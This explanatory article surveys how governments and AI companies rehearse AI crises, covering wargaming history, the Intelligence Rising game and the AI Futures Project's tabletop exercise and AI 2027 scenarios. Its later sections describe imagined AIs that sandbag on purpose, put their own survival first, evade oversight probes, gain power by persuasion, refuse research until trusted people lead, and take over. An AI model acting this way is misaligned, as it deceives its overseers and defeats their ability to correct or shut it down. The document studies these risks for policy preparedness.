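# How governments and AI companies respond to risks from powerful AI, in exercises and in practice

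## Who can respond to AI risk, and what a scenario exercise is

Responding to AI risk means preventing, noticing, stopping and repairing harm from powerful AI systems. This work falls to the few companies that build those systems, the outside experts who test them, and governments. Much of it has no settled procedure yet, so researchers and officials have begun to rehearse it in scenario exercises, in which people play presidents, ministers and company heads and decide how to handle a hypothetical crisis. RAND (2026), an American research organisation that runs some of these exercises, warns that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent problem.

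### The companies and what they know

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a company adjusts by training on data until the model can do useful work. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. There are few of them because training at that level takes many thousands of specialised chips, months of running time, and engineers who know how to keep a training run from failing. Most of these companies keep their best models on servers they own or rent, and sell access over the internet. Some also publish the weights of certain models, and nobody can recall those weights once others have downloaded them.

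Anyone who wants to know what an unreleased model can do, or what it has done recently, has to ask the company that developed it, which has the activity logs, the safety test results and the staff who can interpret both. A government can buy access like any other customer, or negotiate earlier access, as the UK's AI Security Institute, a public body that tests models, has done. Neither gives it a continuous record of what happens inside the company. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports the same worry among officials and analysts who played through an AI emergency. They said that the talent is mostly in private companies, and that the government would need the owners or operators of affected networks to tell it how the AI was behaving. Companies sometimes depend on others too. Governments have intelligence services and police powers, and a victim may notice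 an intrusion before the developer does.

Deployment means putting a model to use, including inside the company for research, coding and testing. This internal deployment can begin well before any customer sees the model. It often involves AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a terminal. Testers may switch off a model's safeguards to measure what dangerous things it can do without them. Most of the publicly known intrusions by frontier developers' agents in 2026 began in the companies' own tests and training runs. A rule that takes effect only when a product goes on sale comes too late for these intrusions.

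The worst case that the exercises rehearse is loss of control, in which the people responsible for an AI system cannot stop or correct what it does in time to prevent harm. This can happen even if the system's developers later manage to switch it off.

### The steps of a response

Suppose an AI agent enters a computer without permission. The response has six steps, though in practice people take several at once and go back to others.

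Prevention comes before the event. Developers publish safety frameworks, which tie levels of model capability to required safeguards. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. A developer may also pause, which means temporarily halting a stated activity, such as a type of training, testing or release. It may carry on with everything else. Detection happens when somebody notices the problem, usually an employee or a victim. It could also be an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its models and records.

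Attribution means finding out who or what caused an attack or incident, whether a criminal, a foreign state or an AI agent acting on nobody's orders. Containment means stopping the incident from spreading, by shutting the agent down, cancelling its passwords or cutting off a network. Disclosure means telling the victims, the authorities and the public. Correction means removing the cause or repairing the damage, for example by retraining the model, imposing fines or passing new laws.

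Several of these steps may involve a governance institution, which is a body with the power or standing to constrain or check a developer. These institutions include regulators, legislatures, courts, crisis councils, public AI institutes, auditors and company boards. Their powers differ by country, so the table gives only the usual basis on which each can act.

| Step | Who can take it | On what authority |
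|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Developer; legislature and regulator | Ownership of the model and the company's own safety framework; statute |
| Detect | Developer; embedded evaluator or public AI institute; operator of the affected network | Own records; contract or testing agreement; ownership of the network |
| Attribute | Developer; police; intelligence agencies | Own logs; warrants and subpoenas; intelligence law |
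| Contain | Developer; cloud provider; network operator; court | Control of the servers; terms of service; ownership; injunction |
| Disclose | Developer; victim; legislature | Choice or a legal duty to report; the same; hearings and subpoenas |
| Correct | Developer and its board; regulator; court | Company law; orders and fines under statute; damages |

The developer appears in every row, and in most of them it can act within minutes and without anyone's permission. A court or regulator needs facts before it can act, and those often have to come from the developer. Crisis powers are even less certain. No US federal law specifically authorizes the government to order a dangerous model shut down, so a president who wanted to do so would have to stretch emergency statutes written for war production, communications networks or foreign trade. A playbook would help here. It is a plan, written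 before a crisis, for who does what, in which order and on what authority.

### From the Prussian army to AI

Armies were the first to rehearse decisions of this kind on a large scale. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) traces the modern wargame to two Prussian officers, von Reiswitz and his son, who in the 1820s wrote rules for representing tactical manoeuvres. In 1824 the chief of the Prussian general staff saw their *Kriegsspiel* and introduced it to the army. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) dates the Prussian beginnings to the late 18th century, probably because it counts less developed games.

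A British war game of 1905 shows how an exercise can test a planning assumption. Major General Grierson spent five months playing out a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to carry the British army across the Channel with 42 ships in seven days. In the game, only 22 ships were running by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. In its wargaming handbook, the Ministry of Defence says the changes that followed contributed to Germany's failure in 1914. That is a large claim for one exercise, and the handbook is openly meant to revive wargaming in the British forces. The shipping figures are more persuasive, because playing the game meant calculating a crossing time that planners had assumed.

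Scenario exercises also draw on scenario planning. In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, including Pierre Wack, wrote several contrasting accounts of the future oil market, while other firms relied on a single forecast. They told managers that supply might be sharply disrupted, and the 1973 oil crisis made their method famous. Avin (2024) writes in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* that scenario planners explore a range of futures as one team, while wargames use role-play to put people in opposition.

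RAND's nuclear exercises of the early 1990s fall somewhere between the two. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes groups of six to twelve people who acted as advisers to an American president. They first wrote him a memo about the day the nuclear balance changed, then one about the day after someone used a nuclear weapon. Finally they went back to "the day before", months or years earlier, and asked which policies might have prevented or softened the crisis. This last step is an early form of backcasting, which means asking afterwards what people should have done earlier. The team had considered a game with two opposing sides but dropped the idea because the runs might have differed too much to compare well.

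The AI exercises borrow from all of this. RAND now runs a version of "The Day After" in which a national security council faces rogue AI agents. Avin and colleagues designed a role-play that grew into Intelligence Rising, a game about a race between states and companies. Avin's group takes its case for role-play from the policy scholar Edward Parson, who thought it suited problems where the outcome depends on how several parties' decisions interact, nobody has a good list of the options, and many complex organisations may have to work together. A crisis over an AI system fits that description well.

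### How a turn produces a finding

A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based simulation in which people take assigned roles and decide how to respond to an unfolding scenario. Each role comes with interests and powers, but usually no script. Play moves in turns that each represent a period of time, such as a week in some crisis games or a year or two in the early games of Avin and colleagues. An inject is new information that the organisers give players during an exercise to change the situation. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Exercise Descriptions* lists written messages, simulated telephone calls and videotapes among the ways to deliver one.

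Adjudication means deciding what results from the players' actions, and much of a game's credibility depends on it. In free adjudication, an umpire uses professional judgement. Rigid adjudication applies fixed rules and data, while semi-rigid adjudication lets the umpire overrule them. In a consensual game, players and umpires decide the result together. Free adjudication can handle a move that nobody foresaw, but the outcome then depends on the umpire's beliefs about the world. Fixed rules can be inspected, but they fail when a player does something the designer left out.

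In an invented example of a scenario exercise, five people sit around a table: the chief executive and the security chief of a frontier developer, the director of a national cyber agency, the manager of a container port, and a minister. The turn covers two days. The facilitator hands the port manager a note, called an inject, with the news that somebody is changing the order in which the cranes unload ships, using commands sent from a rented cloud server. The security chief privately gets a second note explaining that the server is his company's and runs an unreleased coding agent.

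The players have twenty minutes. The security chief wants to shut the agent down immediately. The chief executive agrees, but wants the lawyers to review the matter before anyone calls the port. The cyber director suspects a foreign state and asks the cloud provider who is renting the server. The minister asks whether she can order the agent shut down, and none of the players knows.

The facilitator now adjudicates. The shutdown works. No rule covers the cloud provider's response, so she gives it a one-in-three chance of answering within two days without a court order and rolls a die. A one or a two would mean it answers in time, but she rolls a four, so it doesn't. At the end of the turn, the cranes are back to normal and a government is preparing to accuse a country that was not involved.

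The note-taker has recorded that the man who knew the cause had no duty to tell the woman who was looking for it, and that the minister did not know her own powers. In the backcast, the players say that a year earlier they would have wanted a duty to report and a named contact on each side. Smith and colleagues describe how RAND's analysts compare notes from several runs of the same scenario to find the questions that determined the players' decisions. One group getting stuck in the port game is only an anecdote, but if other groups get stuck at the same place, the organisers have found a gap in the arrangements as these players understood them. The game cannot be used to estimate how likely the secret note or the delay would be, because the organisers wrote the note and a die caused the delay.

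### Short games, long games and written scenarios

Exercise formats are easier to tell apart by what the players do than by how long they last. Yale New Haven Health's *Exercise Types*, a hospital system's planning guide, allows two to five hours for a game and four to eight for a tabletop exercise, but RAND's AI tabletops take two hours, with ten to sixteen people who need no preparation.

In a decision game, two or more teams usually compete under rules that determine the consequences of their choices, and those consequences carry into later rounds. The game takes an afternoon to play, but the rules must be written and tested first. It produces a record of what each choice led to. In a tabletop exercise, the players are mostly on the same side and talk through an emergency. This takes little enough effort to repeat with different people, and it reveals gaps such as a missing power, an unanswered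 question, or a plan that two departments read differently.

A full-scale wargame occupies opposing teams and umpires for days or, in Grierson's case, months. It can show delays and shortages that build up over many moves, which a two-hour discussion would miss. The main demand is on senior people's time, and few organisations can run one twice. (The American emergency services use "full-scale exercise" for a different kind of event, in which agencies send real staff and equipment to a site. FEMA's *Continuum of Exercises* ranks it as needing the most planning and training time.) The Ministry of Defence cites American experience to argue that most wargames should be cheap, frequent and small.

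In a written scenario, one or a few authors work out a chain of events in detail, often over months. Any number of people can then read it and dispute it step by step, whereas a game rarely produces such a complete argument. But a written scenario has no players, so no opponent can make a move that the author had not thought of. The reader is also passive, which Avin notes is true of most ways of exploring AI futures.

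### What a game is for

Elizabeth M. Bartels, who co-directs RAND's Center for Gaming, divides policy games into four kinds by purpose. A system exploration game collects what different experts know about a problem and examines how its parts connect. A game of alternative conditions changes one circumstance between runs and compares the players' decisions. An innovation game asks players for new options, and an evaluation game tests an existing plan under difficult conditions and judges it against a standard. The port scenario could be used for any of these purposes. Its organisers could watch where information fails to get through, run the scenario again with a law that requires the developer to report within a day, ask players to invent a way of warning ports, or give them the government's real playbook and see whether it works.

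Evaluation exercises are the kind most likely to annoy their sponsors. The Ministry of Defence gives the example of FMC Corporation, an American maker of armoured vehicles, which used a game to test a merger that its head had favoured for two years. The results kept pointing to a different partner. The head had his team repeat the game with new assumptions before he finally accepted the result. He then asked why nobody had told him that the merger was "such a dumb idea", and an employee answered that the idea had been the head's own.

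Exercises can also be used for training, which gives players practice in making decisions. A training game may succeed even if nobody outside the room learns anything new. Bartels considers the benefits for military education well documented. An article in Lawfare also distinguishes teaching from exploration and analysis, and Rich Girven says the goal of RAND's AI exercises is preparedness, not prediction. One event can serve both training and analysis to some extent, but the two aims call for different designs. A trainer may steer the scenario towards the lesson the players came to learn, but an analyst who did so would find only what the organisers had put there. In 1966, Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College advised designers to choose one of the two as the primary objective.

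## Intelligence Rising: 43 games of a race between states and companies

Intelligence Rising is a game in which teams race to build very powerful AI. Its designers made it mainly for teaching, but three of them have also published what they believe they learned from 43 games about how such a race might go, so people now cite it as evidence. How good that evidence is depends on how much of each result came from the players rather than the rules.

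### From free role-play to a structured game

In July 2017 Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), joined a three-person role-play about the future of AI at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group in Oxford. It "did not end well", according to CSER's page about the game, *Intelligence Rising*. Over the next two years Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher tried out similar role-plays at more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants. Players took roles in governments, companies, advocacy groups or bodies such as the UN, and could do anything they had time to think of. The organisers wanted them to be realistic but not timid. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten was to be something the player thought had only a 10 percent chance of happening.

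One of these games ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 percent, a universal basic income, and a Chinese plan for a small city on Mars. Newspapers were reporting that somebody had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. Their sources' estimates of the chance that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 percent. Such open-ended games covered many possibilities, but Avin and colleagues struggled to find patterns across them, and every outcome depended on the facilitator's judgement.

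So they narrowed the game to four teams: the governments of the United States and China, and two companies, at first Google's parent Alphabet and the Chinese firm Tencent. A five-day workshop in late summer 2019 produced this version, the first complete structured one. It left out other organisations because, as Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) recall in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, teams in the free-form games that could neither do advanced AI research nor regulate it had few moves and rarely changed the ending. The pandemic forced the game online in 2020. All 43 games used the online rules, although from 2022 some groups played in person again, using laptops.

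### One turn

Each turn represents two years. A session lasts about four hours and often covers ten to fourteen years, or five to seven turns. Each team has scores for soft power, hard power (military force), cyber power and budget. It also has a research capacity, which the designers call "talent" and which represents data and computing power as well as researchers.

Each turn starts with the facilitator describing the state of the world. The teams negotiate, and then each commits to its moves without knowing what the others have chosen. A team can take up to two policy actions per turn, anything from offering visas to AI researchers to blockading Taiwan. The limit is meant to make attention scarce.

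The team also divides its research capacity among projects on a technology tree, a chart on which advanced technologies become available only after somebody has developed the earlier ones. The tree has one lane for AI that handles language and models the world, and another for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. A team can keep its policy actions or research secret from the others.

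The facilitator then resolves all the moves at once. In the first structured version, a team rolled one die for each unit of talent it had put into a project. Policy actions need more judgement. If the American team tries to nationalise a company, for example, the facilitator may require it to pass an extra check that represents opposition in Congress or a legal challenge by the company. New AI products bring "concerns", the game's word for harmful side effects, which lower a global stability score unless a team deals with them. An American election takes place every second turn and is decided by a die roll, with some allowance for factors such as unemployment and foreign interference.

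### The final safety roll

The technology at the top of the tree is radically transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team can build it as an AGI that pursues its own goals or as "comprehensive AI services", a collection of more specialised systems. Either way, the team must roll dice to find out whether its system is safe. Earlier safety research improves the odds. Several teams often reach this point on the final turn, and each rolls separately. If any system is unsafe, the outcome is bad for everyone.

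This rule is harsher than it looks, because each additional system lowers the chance that all of them are safe. Suppose that three teams build such a system and that each system is independently safe with probability 0.7 (an illustrative number, not one from the game). The chance that all three are safe is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so catastrophe follows about two times in three. For the joint chance to be 0.7, each system would need to be safe with probability 0.888.

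If one of the three makes its own system perfectly safe, the other two still have to roll, and the chance that both succeed is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The chance would be the same if the careful team had built nothing. A team's own caution can therefore raise the chance only to 0.49, and to go higher it has to change what its rivals do.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude from their games that good outcomes almost always require coordination, but this follows almost by arithmetic from the rule. The rule may well be right, but more games can't test whether one unsafe system among several safe ones would be a catastrophe. Using separate dice also assumes that each system's safety is independent of the others', when real systems may share the same flaw or rely on the same published safety research. If they were all safe or all unsafe together, the joint chance in the illustration would stay at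 0.7 however many teams took part.

### A treaty that collapsed

After one online game that Gruetzemacher ran, the players wrote down what they had done and why. Two people played the United States, and one each played China, Tencent and Alphabet. The US players spent six years of game time negotiating a treaty to stop most research into new AI capabilities and make safety research public. The players named it the Singapore Agreement, after the voice channel where they held most of the talks. At one hurried moment, the China player posted a revised draft that left out a promise not to hack anyone, and a US player signed it without noticing the omission.

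China had been secretly building up cyber power from the start. Under the rules, a team won if it stayed three points ahead of every other team for a round in one of its powers, and China was getting close. The Americans privately agreed to let Alphabet break the treaty to research cyber weapons. Alphabet pursued AGI instead, and did so publicly because its player had not really understood how secret moves worked. The Americans had already used both their actions for the turn, and one of them later described two minutes of pulling his hair out.

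In one game, China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers. Alphabet rolled for AGI with its one remaining unit of talent and failed. A newly elected American president responded with nuclear weapons, but a Chinese-led coalition won through its lead in cyber power. The coalition then spent years checking its own AI system before rolling a ten-sided die, which determined that the system was safe.

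Some of this could happen outside a game. The treaty had no arbiter and did not bind the companies that nobody was playing, which carried on with their research. The rest came from the game's rules and players. The Americans cheated because China was nearing a victory condition, and the limit of two actions kept them from stopping Alphabet. The player in charge of China had played before, expected the others to be kind people from the AI safety community, and set out to teach them a lesson about ruthless opponents. One of the Americans admitted that he had kept switching between imitating a real administration and doing what he thought was right.

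### How the facilitators drew their conclusions

Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher ran the 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of the games, then led the three through a structured exercise. Each separately listed what policymakers should know, which storylines recurred, and how his views had changed. Together they then sorted the answers into clusters.

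The evidence is therefore the recollections of three people who designed and ran the game and also wrote the paper. To refresh their memories, they had report forms for only 17 of the 43 games and client reports for about a quarter. They had also exchanged lessons throughout those four years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent observers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge all of this. They mostly describe frequency in phrases such as "most games" or "quite a few games", which makes it hard to tell a pattern from a few memorable games.

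The players were an unusual group. Five of the games were played at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which is very interested in AI risk. The rest were for existing groups, including seven think tanks or charities, seven university courses and four AI companies. The published breakdown has no category for governments. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Their knowledge probably made the technical moves more realistic, but it doesn't mean that any of the players knew how a ministry makes decisions.

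### Players or rules

The game's rules explain the slowness of governments better than they explain the other findings. In most games, companies release something new that causes trouble, and governments deal with it while the companies work on the next system. Some players on government teams were still busy with misinformation and data governance while companies pursued large-scale automation of jobs. Global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and could be down to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

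But the designers built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and governments could take only two actions every two years, which would make any government look slow. The designers also made technology advance faster than they expected, though they now say real progress has been closer to the game's pace than to their own estimates.

The players were partly responsible for how the games turned out, because government teams could regulate early or invest in foresight and few did so effectively. The facilitators attribute this to a lack of inventive ideas and recommend that governments bring in outside experts sooner. They may be right, but two or three people without a civil service may also run out of policy ideas faster than a real government would.

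Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, a news report from March 2025, quotes the facilitators' description of firms "emphasizing safety to governments but often deprioritizing it internally". Company teams spent much of their time telling both governments that AI safety was important, and some tried to get those governments to pay for it. Near the end, they put most of their research into reaching the system at the top of the tree, then rushed the safety work they had skipped. In almost all games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy such a system the choice to wait, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns.

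This is the most striking result in the study, because many of those players came from backgrounds where people worry about AI safety. The rules encouraged racing, since talent assigned to safety can't be used in the race and there is a prize for winning. But the designers formalised the victory conditions only in the online version, and Avin and colleagues had noticed before then that players in almost all games kept pursuing more advanced technology with all the resources they had, even after earlier advances had proved risky. So the prize can't be the whole explanation. The technology tree may also be part of it, since people who have given up an afternoon to play a game probably want to see the technologies at the top.

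In the Singapore game, China spent years checking its system before deploying it, a possible exception to the claim that no team ever waited. If that game was one of the 43, the claim may hold only for teams that still have rivals. The facilitators also saw players agree to pause development before anyone had reached AGI. Those games often ended better, though the facilitators suspect such caution is less realistic.

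There is less evidence that attention fades. The facilitators say governments sometimes take strong action on AI safety early and then move on to other goals. No rule makes players lose interest, so this looks more like their own behaviour. Still, players have only two actions, so taking up a new concern leaves less room for old ones, and the American team also has elections to think about. Some American teams used their actions before an election only to win it.

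Gruetzemacher told Axios that the race is "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States". In the game, a die helps decide who takes power, and then the same players have to play a president from the other party. The facilitators found that even American players are not good at making that switch.

Cooperation usually began with the government, which nationalised a company or entered into a partnership with it. The players in charge of China and its technology company often sat at one table and planned everything together without being told to. American companies were more likely to act without their government's knowledge, but players rarely made audits a priority. Even in a public-private partnership, the American companies often kept the final decision on whether to deploy.

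Much of the contrast between the two countries came from the facilitators, who treated full nationalisation as acceptable in China but required extra checks in the United States. The rest may have come from the players, most of whom were from Europe or the United States. Many were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also observe that, in the games, China usually acts more responsibly and predictably on AI safety than the United States does. This may only reflect what these players imagine about Beijing, so it would be unwise to read it as evidence about Beijing itself.

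Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. In those, the facilitator could use an optional rule called a defection check, in which she secretly asks each party whether it will comply or try to cheat. Cheating is harder if the players have put work into verification, but usually at least one party with substantial research capacity cheats. The rule makes this easy because the facilitator suggests cheating to every team just when it could be decisive. A real government would have to think of cheating itself and find people to do it quietly.

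"At least one" is also an easy condition to meet. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that four parties each independently keep their word with probability 0.8. All four comply with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so at least one cheats in 59 percent of games even though each party is normally honest. The same arithmetic applies to real treaties among several parties, so verification has to work on the least reliable of them.

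Secrecy also made theft common. The facilitators list theft of model weights and research secrets among the most frequent events in their games, and the victims often learned of it only near the end of the game. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI. The game's victory conditions encourage such attacks, but the facilitators think a real state might reason the same way if it believed a rival's AI would end its independence.

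### The policy tree and later versions

In 2023 the designers added a policy tree, which brings recent research on governing advanced AI into the game. If government teams acted earlier with the policy tree, then much of their slowness without it came from having to invent policy on the spot. The facilitators' study leaves out the games that used it. A proper comparison would give similar groups the same starting position and only some of them the policy tree. The same method would also work for the defection check and the lag built into government.

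The study also does not measure what players learn. The facilitators had the impression that people left with more respect for uncertainty and a stronger sense that AI could change the world dramatically. A separate research effort was still testing this with surveys and interviews when they wrote. CSER says the team surveys participants before and after the game.

The three facilitators record how their own opinions changed over years of working with the game. They became more worried that a race could lead to direct military conflict, and more accepting of a Chinese victory, provided that an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. Because they had also written the game's rules, they may partly have been learning from their own assumptions.

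Some of those assumptions became outdated. The games gave the leading roles to large firms such as Alphabet and Microsoft, while smaller companies were producing many of the most innovative systems. By March 2025, according to Axios, the company teams could play as OpenAI or the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Gruetzemacher said he wanted to bring the game to Washington, especially to members of the Trump administration. Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that now manages the game, has also taken up other subjects. SXSW London has announced a session called *Decision-Making at the Edge*, with experts from the charity, Google DeepMind and a British research agency, on *Science 2030*, a role-play about the next five years of AI in science.

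The length of a turn also limits what Intelligence Rising can rehearse. Each turn covers two years, which is reasonable for treaties, elections and research programmes. But a government may have only hours to respond to an AI agent that has broken into somebody else's computers, and in this game all of those hours would fall within a single turn.

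## The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise and written scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that studies the future of AI through games and written scenarios. Its best-known work, *AI 2027* (2025), describes month by month how American and Chinese companies might automate their own research and reach superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything, as well as faster and cheaper. The group's tabletop exercise starts partway through that story and lets the players decide how it continues. One player takes the role of the AI. Each turn covers one to three months, compared with two years in Intelligence Rising.

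The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people when it wrote the scenario, and the exercise now starts from that scenario. Because the two methods are not independent, a game that ends the way the scenario does adds little support to either.

### One player knows what the AI wants

A session lasts three to four hours, according to *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an announcement of a 2026 game by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, though one player remembers a game that lasted more than six. The Montréal game starts in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee and codes as well as the company's best engineers. An earlier version started in April 2027. Players take the roles of the US government, the company's leaders, its safety team, China, the press and public,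 and the AIs. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and decides what happens, rolling dice when she is unsure.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI for an afternoon in a tabletop exercise. About a dozen people sat around a table, with the players acting as the president and his chief of staff directly across from him. Before play began, Adler rolled dice to determine his character's values. His AI wasn't evil, but if forced to choose, it would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity.

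In the AI Futures Project's exercise, the AI has its aims from the start and the other players don't know them, whereas in Intelligence Rising a roll at the end of the game settles whether an AI system is safe. A company or a president therefore has to judge the AI by its behaviour, and may wrongly distrust a good one. Players tell of one game in which the American AI really was on humanity's side. Whenever officials tried to find out what it could do, it announced that it was deliberately underperforming, which horrified them. The AI player explained only after the game that he had been trying to ensure a smooth transition.

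Adler points out that a real superintelligence would make better plans than his. But the exercise may exaggerate the danger, because a player who has just learned that his character is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with what its developers want, will probably start plotting at once. Nobody knows whether a real system with flawed training would pursue a goal so steadily.

### What players did when they suspected the AI

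The accounts of these games come from players who chose to write about them, so they show what can happen in the exercise but not how often. The organisers' own summary describes frequency in words instead of counts. According to it, most games end with superintelligence, which follows human intentions in some games but not in others. Cyberattacks happen in every game, an invasion of Taiwan in some, and a world war in a few.

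One player described two games with opposite outcomes. In the first, the American president was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the player expected a real president to be. The United States led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, China's leaders were the worried and competent ones, the American companies and everyone else behaved roughly as the players expected them to in real life, and the AIs won easily.

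The difference came from bargaining power. In the first game, the United States could expect to win the race if talks failed, so China was happy to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. Even trading partners such as Brazil refused to support a Chinese counterproposal because they were afraid to oppose Washington. In the second game, China wanted the pause but had nothing to offer a country that was ahead and didn't believe in the danger.

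The American companies in the second game did test their AI, but the tests looked for flagrant misbehaviour. The AI passed because it sought power within certain ethical limits. It gained power mostly by persuasion. Everyone with any influence soon needed an AI adviser, and the AIs exploited every conflict between humans. When a power struggle broke out inside one company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any request. Missile strikes destroyed many data centres, which made Taiwan more important because each month of its chip production was now a larger share of the world's remaining chips.

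The two games are hard to treat as an experiment on which government takes the danger seriously, which Bartels would call a game of alternative conditions, because the AI player draws the AI's goals at random and a different group of people might have bargained differently. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively. The game also started only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time. The player who wrote the account was not sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in these exercises.

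In another game, the Trump administration had taken over the leading company, and the American AI refused to do any more capabilities research until people it trusted were in charge. It was still willing to sabotage China's programme. The humans had no way to check whether the AI would choose good people to lead it.

### The committee's decision in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses a model, Agent-4, to make its research 50 times faster than it would be without AI. OpenBrain's safety researchers have found two worrying signs. Copies of Agent-4 do some of their safety research better with random noise added to their internal activity. Noise would normally make the work worse, so it may be disrupting a deliberate effort to do badly. The researchers' probes, tools that detect which topics a model is processing, also keep picking up deception and AI takeover.

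None of this proves what Agent-4 is trying to do. A whistleblower goes to the press, and the government puts officials on a joint oversight committee with the company's leaders. The committee has to decide whether to keep using the model. The safety researchers want to return to an older one while they investigate, but that would slow OpenBrain so much that it would lose its lead over DeepCent, a Chinese company only two months behind.

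The story has two endings. If the committee carries on, extra training makes the warning signs disappear, but Agent-4 keeps its goals and designs a successor that is loyal to it. That successor makes itself indispensable to the government, reaches an agreement with its Chinese counterpart and eventually wipes out humanity. If the committee slows down, OpenBrain confirms that Agent-4 is misaligned, shuts it down and builds models whose reasoning people can read. Humans stay in control, but only very few of them do, and the committee ends up debating whether "everyone" includes people outside the United States and what should restrain the committee itself.

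The AI Futures Project chose these events, including Agent-4's misalignment and the successful shutdown in the second ending, but says it was not trying to reach any particular ending. The team wrote each period as a continuation of the one before, reached the catastrophe first, and then added a branch to show a more hopeful outcome. It doesn't endorse many of the actions in the hopeful branch and considers the branch's technical assumptions optimistic. In its later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it, and the shutdown of Agent-4 no longer succeeds.

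A long scenario is also unlikely to come true in full, even if every step in it is a good guess. If a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance of following from the last, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. Similarly, the 2027 in the title was the single year the authors thought most likely when they published, but their medians, the dates by which they thought the chance was even, were somewhat later.

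### Scenario scrutiny

The committee scene can be used to test policies as well as to forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* uses it to test strict liability, a rule that would make AI developers pay for harm even if they had not been careless. Such a law might have prevented some risky products earlier in the story. But it is hard to see how it would help the committee, since DeepCent is still two months behind and there may be no courts left to award damages if Agent-4 takes over.

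Scenario scrutiny means writing a plausible story in which a proposed policy makes the world better, and asking at each step what would happen next and who could gain by acting differently. A defender of liability could respond to this scrutiny by saying that liability is meant for a different danger, such as criminals misusing AI. The AI Futures Project accepts that reply, and the two sides can then argue about which future is more likely, which is a more definite question than whether liability is good.

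Passing the test does not show that a policy is good. The group compares a scenario to the blueprint that a building firm submits with its bid. A client shouldn't award the contract just because a firm submitted a blueprint, but the blueprint makes bad bids easier to spot.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published its own plan as a written scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction, and the blogger Scott Alexander calls it a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that its six authors don't think people can prevent superintelligence, only delay it. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

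In one scenario, Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027. A year later, AI is the main issue in the presidential election, and the candidates argue over five plans. Kokotajlo described these plans to Lawfare, and the table lists them from fastest to slowest.

| Plan | What the United States does | Deal with China? |
|---|---|---|
| D | Races as fast as it can | No |
| C | Slows by a few months but keeps its lead | No |
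| B | Slows, and holds China back with export controls, sabotage or even strikes | No |
| A | Continues cautiously, with each side able to check the other | Yes |
| S | Shuts development down | Yes |

The authors recommend Plan A. Under the deal, new AI chips go to two kinds of data centre. The first kind only serves customers, whose questions stay as private as they are today. Slow connections between the chips make it very inefficient to train a model there. Companies do their research and training in the second kind, where inspectors from the United States, China and other countries make sure that the activity is logged and published. The American and Chinese governments therefore don't have to trust each other, and outside scientists can study how each model was trained. Companies in other countries can also use the published methods to catch up. The authors want this because they fear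 a monopoly on AI almost as much as losing control of it.

Change in this slowdown is still fast, though slower than in a race. By the mid-2030s, just 8 percent of Americans have paid work, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo.

The deal could also collapse after years of building data centres. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times as fast, so a hundred times as much would make it about nine times as fast. If the last stretch to superintelligence would have taken a year when the deal began, it would then take about six weeks. Plan A therefore includes a fail-safe in which the countries destroy the new data centres if the deal breaks down, returning to roughly the computing power they had at the start. He thinks the fail-safe makes the plan safer but isn't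 strictly necessary.

Writing the plan out as a story exposed at least one gap. The authors wanted a pause before either country had a superhuman coder, but then realised that much of the technology for verifying a pause did not exist, so they added a crash programme to develop it. Almost nothing important happens in the story until the deal with China, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that this may have been a mistake. He now thinks that serious regulation at home would probably come first and make the deal easier to get.

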